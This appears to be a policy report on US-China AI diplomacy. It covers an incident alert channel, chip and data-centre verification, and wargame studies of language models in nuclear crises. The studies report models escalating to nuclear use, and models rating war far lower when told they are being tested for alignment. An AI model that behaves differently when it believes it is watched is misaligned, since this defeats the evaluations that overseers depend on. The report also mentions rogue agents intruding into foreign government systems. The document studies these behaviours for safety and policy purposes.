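Before September 2026, American and Chinese officials had met once to discuss AI, in Geneva in 2024, with little result. On 20 September 2026, during trade talks in Manhattan, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials. Chip export controls were not up for discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the two sides' first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the meeting.

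Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. The White House announced the outcome on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council announced it the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on the website ChinaTechNews, quotes the two nearly identical texts together. Both establish a dialogue on risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for incidents. The White House refers to "super intelligence" and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the State Council refers to AI and promised it "in November 2026".

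The two names could give officials a way to avoid sending alerts. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, but an official could argue that the term does not cover an ordinary model.

The governments also want different things from the talks. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Asked whether the bilateral dialogue was a sufficient framework, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said that the UN should be the main channel but that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*). An alert channel can work without agreement on the role of global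 governance or the UN, which is probably why the two sides could announce one.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. He also said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", although American and Chinese interests would not always coincide, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes noted that China's public summary did not list testing or human judgement as topics. Bessent may have been describing an agreed agenda or only his own hopes for it.

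### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the main result as a decision to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The Chinese account also included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

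The dialogue was a separate meeting. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, gave the date as 27 November and said officials were preparing it within the trade consultation mechanism. On 24 November, the Chinese news site Caixin still described the next round as due in November, beside an opinion article by Gilad Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*. Abiri argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which is similar to the exchange on testing that Bessent had described.

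Neither government appears to have published a result by early December, so it is unclear whether the meeting of 27 November took place. If it did, the officials may have settled details they prefer to keep private. But other governments can't rely on details they haven't seen, and they still have only a two-sentence announcement of the channel.

Linking the AI dialogue to trade has advantages, because Bessent and He already meet regularly and have influence with their presidents. But the trade truce comes up for renewal in January, and in the days before the Shenzhen summit the United States tightened its chip restrictions and China threatened countermeasures. If the trade talks broke down, the AI dialogue could easily end too, just when the two governments would most need a reliable way to explain an accident.

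### What the two sides have not settled

The White House and the Chinese government have not publicly defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear what kind of notification each side would give. The experts who spoke to VOA disagree about what would trigger an alert. Triolo expects one when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

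If the Medicare portal had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have required a warning and Chan's would not. The American proposal in September concerned incidents that count as national security threats, and an AI agent in a foreign government's files might or might not count as one. A low trigger would give officials more practice and more data, and they would find out whether the channel works before they urgently needed it. With a high trigger, officials would pay attention to each message, but the first one might well arrive in the middle of a crisis.

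Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A channel suits accidents better, since a government that has ordered an attack is unlikely to announce it. She adds that both leaders should quickly learn of any incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure. That would require a duty officer with the authority to wake them, and neither government has said who would staff the channel. Triolo thinks it would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. The obvious American candidate is CAISSI, which had no permanent leader in November.

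A government that receives an alert could acknowledge it, ask questions, isolate the affected computers or demand that the sender shut the agent down. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the United States and China lack shared criteria for sending an alert and a common understanding of how to respond to one. He fears that one of them could misread a technical event as an attack. A telephone line alone does not solve this, because either side can refuse a call. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and Beijing declined.

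Open-weight models make the arrangement lopsided. Bessent described the channel as a way for either government to report serious incidents involving its own models. An American company that runs a closed model on its own computers can search its logs, but a Chinese company that has published a model's weights has no record of what other people do with it. So even if both governments reported everything they knew, most alerts about misuse would probably come from the American side, and some politicians in Washington would take this as proof that Beijing was cheating. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Under a fairer rule, each government would report what it learns about an incident, whoever built the model.

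### A severity scale

Governments could decide which AI incidents to report by grading them, as nuclear regulators do. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale runs from 1 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Officials consider the effect on people and the environment, the damage inside the plant, and how many layers of protection failed. Chernobyl and Fukushima are rated level 7, and Three Mile Island level 5. With a similar scale for AI, Washington and Beijing could agree to report every incident at level 2 or above.

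Counting failed layers of protection would also work well for AI incidents. At Hugging Face, several safeguards failed but the known harm was limited, so a scale based on harm alone would have put the attack near the bottom. Nuclear regulators cap such near misses at level 3 because nobody outside the facility has been harmed. An AI scale could set the same kind of cap, which would keep public alarm in proportion.

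The harm from an AI incident would be harder to measure than a release of radiation, which physicists can express in a common unit. No such unit covers a stolen database, a blackout and a false video. A measure of harm would also leave out whether somebody ordered the action, which is what a rival government most wants to know.

The country where a nuclear event happens rates its severity, and first ratings can be far too low. Japan rated Fukushima at level 4 on 12 March 2011, level 5 six days later and level 7 a month after the accident. Officials had poor information, as they would after an AI incident. A severity scale for such incidents would therefore work better for comparing cases afterwards than for deciding in the first hours whether to send a warning.

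### A duty to notify

The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every state, use four yes-or-no questions instead of a precise grade. A health ministry asks whether an outbreak's impact is serious, whether the outbreak is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread across borders, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. If any two answers are yes, the state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO). The state has 48 hours to assess the event and another 24 to report it.

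Officials could adapt these questions to AI with little change. The Medicare intrusion was not very serious, but it was unusual and crossed a border, so two answers would have been yes. But the 72 hours would have started only when a government found out, so OpenAI's discovery in August would have made no difference without a domestic duty to report it.

The treaty also lets the WHO act on information from other sources and ask a government to confirm it within 24 hours. This is perhaps its most valuable feature, because a state can't be sure of hiding an outbreak by not reporting it. The WHO used this power on 1 January 2020 to ask China about a cluster of pneumonia in Wuhan. China replied on 3 January, after the deadline, and the treaty has no penalty for late replies. Reporting honestly can also harm a country. After South Africa announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, many countries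 closed their borders to its travellers within days. Similarly, if a country reported a runaway AI agent, others might ban its companies' products.

A worldwide duty to report incidents would need an agency to receive the reports, and the United States is unlikely to accept one. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). The United States and China could still use the questions and deadlines in their own channel, and other pairs of countries could do the same.

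### Whether to tell a rival

The best reason to disclose an accident to a rival is that the rival may otherwise treat it as an attack. Imagine that Chinese officials find an American company's agent in a government network, and that before hearing anything they think there is a 30% chance that Washington sent it. They believe that Washington would send an alert after 80% of accidents, and after 10% of deliberate attacks as a cover story. If an alert arrives, the chance of an attack falls to

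0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 5%.

If none arrives, it rises to

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 66%.

A working channel thus makes silence look suspicious. That suspicion would be reasonable if developers noticed their accidents quickly, but OpenAI took at least 44 days to notice the one in Australia. If American officials would hear of only 20% of accidents in time to send an alert, silence should leave the estimate at about 33%, hardly more than before. Officials in Beijing who assumed the Americans would hear of 80% in time would be badly wrong. Both governments would be safer if each knew how long the other's companies take to notice accidents.

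The example also shows that no procedure can remove the suspicion that an alert is false. If Beijing suspected that Washington would send a false alert after 60% of its attacks, a message would lower Beijing's estimate of the chance that the incident was an attack only to about 24%. The less each government trusts the other, the more it will worry about false alerts, so the channel will be least persuasive when relations are worst. Records that the receiving side can check against its own logs would help more than assurances.

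Sending an alert also carries risks. It can reveal that a company has an unreleased model, what that model can do and which of its safeguards failed. If the victim has not yet fixed the flaw the agent used, a careless description could help the rival exploit it elsewhere. Companies may fear lawsuits. A rival's newspapers might present the admission as proof that American AI is unsafe, as American politicians would do with a Chinese admission.

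Most of these drawbacks depend on how much the message contains. The receiving government needs to know which of its systems the agent entered and when, whether the agent is still active, how to recognise its traffic and whom to call. It does not need to know the model's name or how it was trained. EconoTimes reports that Chan likewise expects cooperation to start with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hinder even this. Triolo told VOA that the channel could stay useful in periods of tension, but its durability would depend on how the two sides protect the information they receive.

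A harder objection is that the United States would give away part of its lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He thinks the modest outcome of the September summit may be near the limit of what the relationship allows, but he still sees value in dialogue as a way to build confidence. His concern applies much more to exchanging testing methods than to alerts, because a method for finding dangerous skills in a model can also help engineers improve those skills. A rival would have learned almost nothing about building a better model from the warning that Australia needed in June.

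The experts at VOA have modest expectations for the next meeting. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University calls a conversation about how each country sees the risks "the low-hanging fruit". American officials could begin with the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI and METR have already published their accounts and discussing it would reveal few secrets. They could ask their Chinese counterparts at what point they would have wanted a call if the agents had entered a company in Shenzhen, and use the answer to start drafting the missing threshold for such calls.

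## Monitoring chips, data centres and training runs

A government has to take much of an incident alert on trust. But it can learn some things about a rival's AI work without the rival's help, because that work needs hardware that outsiders can count. Code and engineers are easy to hide, while the chips that train a leading model fill large buildings, use as much electricity as a town and come from very few factories.

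The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight sets of proposals for monitoring AI hardware, reports that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and that three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the fast memory that AI chips need. The nuclear trade is much less concentrated. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each item that nuclear exporters control. China is building its own chip industry, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as America's Nvidia in 2026.

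### Who has the computing power

The UN Panel's figures for the American and Chinese shares come from Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, who collected public data on about 500 of the largest known clusters. A cluster is a group of chips that can work on one task together. Other ways of counting give China a smaller share:

| What researchers counted | United States | China |
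|---|---|---|
| Known large clusters, by location, March 2025 | 75% | 15% |
| Chips since 2022, from customs and production records | 72% | About 10% |
| Chips by owner, end of 2025 | 71% for five companies alone | Just over 5% |

The American lead is large by every measure, but China's share varies threefold between measures. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the clusters in their dataset make up only 10–20% of the world's capacity, though they think the national shares are broadly representative. They also note that customers can use a cluster from another country. A Federal Reserve staff note (2026) treats the Chinese cluster data as a lower bound because little information is available. The ownership figure, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, leaves out smuggled chips.

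Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. (Nvidia's H100 is the usual yardstick for comparing AI chips.) The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China. The range draws on two estimates that overlapped, one based on reports of chips leaving legal supply chains and the other on the resale market inside China.

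### What outsiders could see of one training run

Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 operations, which Belfield treated as the frontier in 2024. Each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40% of an H100's rated maximum. The run then takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours.

The company needs about 32,000 chips to finish in 90 days (2,160 hours). They draw about 45 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking. That assumption is realistic, since xAI's Colossus, the largest cluster in March 2025, needed 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts each.

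The chips alone would cost around a billion dollars at 2025 prices, but they would be only about 0.2% of the world's stock. That stock passed 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

A satellite could photograph the building and its cooling equipment, and the cooling equipment is the best feature for telling a data centre from a warehouse. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for sites above about 10 megawatts, so this one would be easy to find. But the pictures could not show whether the chips were being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

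The grid operator would see a new customer using as much power as about 37,000 households. It would probably know about the site before it showed up in satellite images, because the company has to ask for a connection before it can switch anything on. Meter readings alone might not show whether the site is a data centre or a factory.

A customs office would see the chips only if they crossed a border, perhaps as 4,000 servers with eight chips each. It would have the importer's name and the declared value, but might not know where the servers went next. Customs records are more useful when analysts compare those of two countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips.

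An analyst with all three sources could estimate the site's capacity and probably name its owner. Governments would need more intrusive methods to find out what the chips are being used for.

### Layers of verification

Verification means using technical or legal methods to check whether what a state or company declares is true. Most proposals combine several methods because each covers something the others miss.

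A chip registry would give every advanced chip a number and record each transfer from the factory until the chip is destroyed. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start one. Whoever last signed for a chip would have to account for it if it disappeared. Auditors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 32,000 of 15 million registered chips were missing, a check of 1,400 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. That might only be a clerical error, but auditors would know where to look next. A registry needs little new technology and could probably start sooner than any other layer. Its records would be less complete for chips sold before it existed.

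Governments could also declare their large clusters and planned training runs. Declarations are easy to make and give inspectors something to check, but they prove little by themselves. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large and visible sites, accounts for 15% of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Epoch AI's sales research traces 15.7 million of those chips to an owner. Outsiders can therefore already check a company's declared chip total much better than its declared list of sites.

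Inspectors could count chips in a declared building with ordinary methods, but would find it harder to establish what the chips do. One approach is to have the operator record a training run and then repeat a randomly chosen part of it to see whether the results match. Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables would largely confine a cluster to running existing models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes research on such checks as at an early stage, and proposes switching the chips off where the checks cannot give enough assurance.

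Hardware that reports its own use would reduce the need for visits. To verify a chip's location, for example, a trusted computer sends it a coded message to which only that chip can reply correctly, and times the reply. Light can travel 150 kilometres and back in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within that time is at most 150 kilometres away. Other designs would make a chip stop working unless it regularly received a new digital licence.

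This layer is the least mature. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues still expected devices that could withstand a capable state to take two to five years, though weaker versions might be ready within months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) lists mechanisms on which research must begin early and warns that any that could withstand highly capable AI may be very difficult to build.

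Whistleblowers can explain what a building is for. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, and many more people install chips, supply equipment or keep accounts. Their draft agreement would cancel secrecy contracts that prevent people from reporting violations, and would offer informants and their families asylum. Some countries already protect people who report breaches of AI law, but protection at home does little for engineers whose own government is breaking the agreement. These engineers need asylum most, although they also find it hardest to leave.

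National intelligence is the most mature layer of verification, since the agencies, satellites and informants already exist. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services probably know where the very large data centres are and could find clusters of around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure whether the services could find clusters of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding undeclared clusters is the first part of verification to fail as the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls. Yet the proposals they compare focus more on supervising sites that inspectors already know about.

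### An atomic energy agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets standards for nuclear safeguards, inspects facilities and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. In 2023 Guterres, the Pope and several companies and academics suggested a similar agency for AI. Belfield's International AI Agency would likewise set standards for the most advanced models, check that companies and states follow them, and help more countries benefit from AI. That help would give poorer countries a reason to join.

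He expects the agency to grow in five phases. National institutes test models, then share data and methods, and governments agree on common safeguards at AI summits. Monitoring starts with remote checks, and auditors enter data centres only in the last phase. By late 2026 the institutes had carried out the first phase and part of the second, but no international agency was inspecting data centres.

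The agency's first members would probably be the United States and its allies. Belfield sees advantages in including China, but expects that general hostility, Chinese anger over chip export controls and fears of espionage will prevent it. An agency without China could help allies coordinate, but it couldn't produce an assessment that both Washington and Beijing accept.

Belfield answers three common criticisms of the nuclear comparison. The first is that states do not agree about the danger of AI the way they did about nuclear weapons. He replies that testing will supply evidence. Critics also say that AI is only software, but he points out that training it requires chips and power stations. Finally, some consider the IAEA a failure, and he responds that most assessments judge it remarkably successful.

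### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

Belfield proposes enforcing the agency's standards through a separate Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that the agency had found to follow the safeguards. The registry, audits and security features on the chips would come first, and the export ban last. A state that later complied could buy chips again.

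The agreement could work with few founding members, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the main steps in chip production. The sanction would also remain effective, since AI companies must keep buying new generations of chips to stay competitive.

Belfield acknowledges that a ban would encourage smuggling and that countries such as Saudi Arabia could resent a system that allows only some countries to have the chips. He thinks China would at least gain a way out of the existing export controls. A harder problem is that the sanction would have little effect on the United States. If an American company broke the rules, the US government would have to act, and other members would have to trust it to do so.

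### The draft agreement on superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, published a complete draft agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence too soon. Superintelligence is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and the institute regards it as an extinction threat.

It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, so the run in the example would be a hundred times the limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would also check that the company used only permitted methods. Smaller runs would face no controls.

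Each member would have 120 days to declare the site of every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and open it to monitoring. Large data centres could stay in place under private ownership, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individuals own that many. By the draft's figures, a cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Members would update their registers every 90 days and announce chip transfers two weeks ahead. Monitoring of new chips would start at the factory. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips, and researchers would be interviewed to check compliance.

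Any state could join, but the United States and China would initially be the only members of the Executive Council. Each would have a veto over the technical body that runs the inspections. Taiwan could accept inspections without being a party, as it does for nuclear material.

A state would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's request. But the Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. The draft partly compensates by letting both countries run independent verification and see everything the technical body collects.

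Sanctions would start with extra monitoring and the loss of AI hardware, and extend to trade restrictions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage and military strikes on data centres. Other members would agree not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large clusters.

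This part of the draft is the least convincing. A nuclear power might retaliate if its data centre were bombed, even if it had signed the agreement, and the agreement could then cause the war it is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They propose starting with measures that build confidence and transparency, and a shared assessment would need only those.

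### Objections and replies

Compute measures the scale of a training run but doesn't directly measure how dangerous the model is. A small model trained on biological data could be more useful to a terrorist than a huge one that generates video. Counting chips would not have revealed the attack on Hugging Face either. Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits by capability, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training. Belfield uses the number of operations only to decide which runs deserve closer scrutiny. Compute works well as a threshold for triggering tests, but less well for a ban, which would also stop harmless large models unless the technical body exempted them.

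Efficiency gains are a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. On the same chips, the 45-megawatt run would need 15 megawatts after one year and 5 after two. After about 16 months, it would drop below the 10 megawatts that satellites reliably detect. After four years, 400 chips would be enough.

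Supporters of monitoring can reply that new capabilities usually appear first in the largest runs, so governments that watch the largest sites would still have more than a year to study them and prepare defences. A registry also follows individual chips, so it does not suddenly fail when clusters get smaller, though enforcement costs more as more groups become able to break the rules. Scher and colleagues would slow the gains themselves by restricting research. They concede that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, and policing what thousands of scientists study would be especially hard for democracies.

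Monitoring is much more useful for warning of new models than for controlling existing ones. Inspections cannot recover weights that a developer has published or someone has stolen, and running a copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training the original did. Belfield proposes better security to prevent theft, including chips that make models harder to steal. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using published models, but would ban further training of them above 10^23 operations. That limit would be hard to enforce, because 32 of the chips in the example could reach it in 90 days.

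Companies and armed forces also fear that inspectors would learn their secrets. Some proposed checks avoid this by showing whether a chip is busy without revealing what it computes. Belfield would limit visits to the largest clusters, where inspectors could examine a few randomly chosen racks for signs of tampering. The draft agreement forbids inspectors to take data away and allows less intrusive methods at military sites. But it requires companies to show inspectors all the code and data for medium-sized training runs, and it gives the American and Chinese governments everything the technical body learns, so a French company, for example, would have good reason to object. Governments that want only a shared estimate of capacity could ask for much less, such as the number of chips at each of the largest sites. Rivals can already work out part of that from satellite pictures and sales records,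 so a state would reveal little by confirming it.

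## Crisis simulations and the assessment of military AI

Counting chips shows how much AI a state could run, but not what its armed forces do with it. Governments keep that secret, and the UN Panel's mandate excludes military AI. History is of little help because no great powers have used nuclear weapons in a crisis with each other, and waiting for a real war to show how AI affects escalation would be too dangerous. Researchers therefore put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, into wargames, where players take the decisions of leaders in an invented conflict. The experiments are inexpensive, and several of the researchers publish their prompts and data so that a sceptical government can repeat their work, but it is much harder to determine what the results are evidence of.

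### Eight nations for a fortnight

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment that later studies regularly cite. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each led an invented nation for 14 turns, with each turn representing a day. Some nations wanted to change the world order and others wanted to keep it. Every turn, each copy wrote private reasoning, then picked from 27 actions ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers did not tell the models that the world was simulated. They tested five models, running each ten times in each of three scenarios: a neutral start, a recent invasion and a recent cyberattack.

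No model significantly de-escalated over the fortnight. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never took a nuclear action. GPT-3.5 did so in at most 0.21% of its actions, but its eight nations took almost 600 actions per simulation, so that rate amounts to 1.2 nuclear actions a fortnight. The fifth model, GPT-4-Base, had not been further trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7% of its actions were nuclear, and its output included "We have it! Let's use it" as the justification for one attack.

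Rivera and colleagues also scored each action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. They chose scores that count one nuclear strike as much as five non-violent escalations, such as cyberattacks. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02, an increase of 156%, which they report as 256%.

They present the work as a proof of concept. They warn that the wording of their prompts probably affected the models' behaviour, and that real crises involve delays, chance and longer histories. They suspect that the models learned to escalate from academic writing, which covers how wars grow much more than how they end, but they did not test this.

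### Human experts in the same game

An escalation rate means little unless compared with what people would do. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compares expert players with language models in a two-move wargame about a conflict between the United States and China, with 21 possible actions. The human and model choices agreed on about half of the actions.

Their differences on the other half depended partly on which model the researchers chose and how they used it. A model's aggressiveness changed depending on whether it first wrote out a discussion among the team's members or only stated the team's decision. The written discussions contained little real exchange between the players. The simulations also failed to reproduce the effect of a player's background and personal preferences, so a model told to play a cautious admiral is a poor guide to what a real one would do. The study is stronger evidence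 that models are unreliable substitutes for people than that they are generally more warlike.

### Nuclear crises with newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, facing each other and copies of themselves. They played 21 games, totaling 329 turns. On each turn both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

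At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it. Payne writes in his main text that in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which a rule simulating accidents raised to all-out war. In some footnotes, however, he writes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war itself. The models never used any of the eight concession options, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

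GPT-5.2 lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline but won 75% when there was one, because it would then use nuclear weapons before time ran out. A government that had tested it only without a deadline would have thought it almost too restrained. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they were part of.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used short scenarios instead of a game, which produced far more data. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models chose from a fixed list of responses. Each model answered every version of a question five times, with the options in random order. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers. Nuclear use alone stayed below 2% for every model.

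The real countries named in the questions affected the models' answers more than added sentences about national survival and nuclear strikes did. The models picked a nuclear option in 31% of answers when North Korea was the decision-maker, compared with about 10% when the United States was. The difference may be bias, or the models may be following what each state says about its own weapons. Jensen and colleagues say their study design can't determine which.

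The answers also varied between runs. They were the same in all five runs for only 43% of escalation prompts, and for 24% of them a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked the same question could therefore get conflicting advice on whether to choose a nuclear option. Jensen and colleagues stress that they had no human answers for comparison, asked everything in English and left out options such as consulting an ally.

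In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models on a single decision, whether to launch a nuclear strike. Each advised a nuclear power whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The instructions did not mention civilians and said that the leadership expected to win. Touchent ran three scenarios in four languages, 30 times each. When victory was already certain without a strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Five other models launched in most runs regardless of language.

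| Experiment | Models | Amount of play | How often models chose nuclear options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 5 | 150 simulations | 0 to 0.21% of actions; about 7% for GPT-4-Base |
| Payne | 3 | 21 games | Nuclear use in 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 | About 380,000 answers, on all subjects | Threat or use in 8% to 23% of escalation answers |
| Touchent | 9 | About 3,200 decisions | Launch in 0 to 100% of runs, depending on model, scenario and language |

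Part of this enormous spread comes from what the researchers counted. Payne's 95% is a share of games, and a game with 30 moves counts if one of them is nuclear. Rivera's 0.21% is a share of actions. If GPT-3.5's nuclear actions had been independent of each other, the chance of at least one in a simulation of 571 actions would have been

1 − (1 − 0.0021)^571 ≈ 70%.

In reality, one strike probably led to others, so fewer simulations would have contained any strikes. Still, the same behaviour could appear in a headline as "0.2%" or as "most games", and a diplomat could honestly quote whichever suited her government.

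### How the set-up shapes the result

Two of these experiments tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Jensen and colleagues' questions, it chose nuclear use in 1.9% of escalation answers, the highest rate of the eight models, but it also chose not to escalate more often than any other. In Touchent's English runs, it launched between 53% and 100% of the time. It is hard to tell from these results whether the model is dangerous, because the first experiment presented an uncertain crisis, while the second ordered the model to win and gave it a weapon that guaranteed victory with no downside.

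Touchent deliberately made launching a nuclear strike the best move, to see whether anything would hold the models back. Several had refused to answer when asked directly about a strike, so he presented the decision as a move in a board game. Payne's scenarios also pushed the players towards force. One leader had a reputation for being unpredictable, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Every game had a winner, whereas a real president can accept a small loss and stay in office, and may well prefer that to a nuclear exchange.

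Even apparently neutral instructions can change a model's launch rate. In a further test, Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write all its analysis in English, which it was already doing, and its launch rate rose from 40% to 93%. When he kept the prompt in English but asked for the analysis in Japanese, the rate was 37%.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war, given forecasts about its success, popular support, casualties and cost. Half of the 12,800 prompts began with a sentence stating that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. This sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, with a decrease for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating fell from 27 to almost zero.

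The sentence also changed which facts most affected the ratings. The chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but when it was added, civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12. This was mainly because the chance of success and popular support lost influence, as there was no clear general increase in the weight of civilian deaths. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone, and his sentence was much more explicit than the clues in an ordinary test. Evaluation awareness still clearly matters here too, because an army that made it obvious it was testing a model for restraint could buy a less restrained system than it thought.

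Despite their limits, the simulations show convincingly that a model's restraint in one setting does not carry over to another, and that one response is not enough to assess a model. Researchers cannot use them to estimate how likely AI is to turn a real crisis into a war, because that depends on prompts and institutions that nobody outside the armed forces has seen.

### Advice to human commanders

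No state is known to let a chatbot decide on war. According to Jensen and colleagues, all of the nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Payne writes that no one proposes giving such decisions to language models. The more extreme simulations therefore test an arrangement that governments say they don't want.

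The milder claim that models could influence military decisions humans still make is harder to dismiss. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes how models might help staff officers by summarising documents, predicting an opponent's moves and drafting recommendations. This help would influence what the human decision-maker reads and which options seem normal. Rivera and colleagues worry that commanders could come to rely on such advice and follow it with little thought. Jensen and colleagues add that tools that readily suggest nuclear threats could make those threats seem more ordinary.

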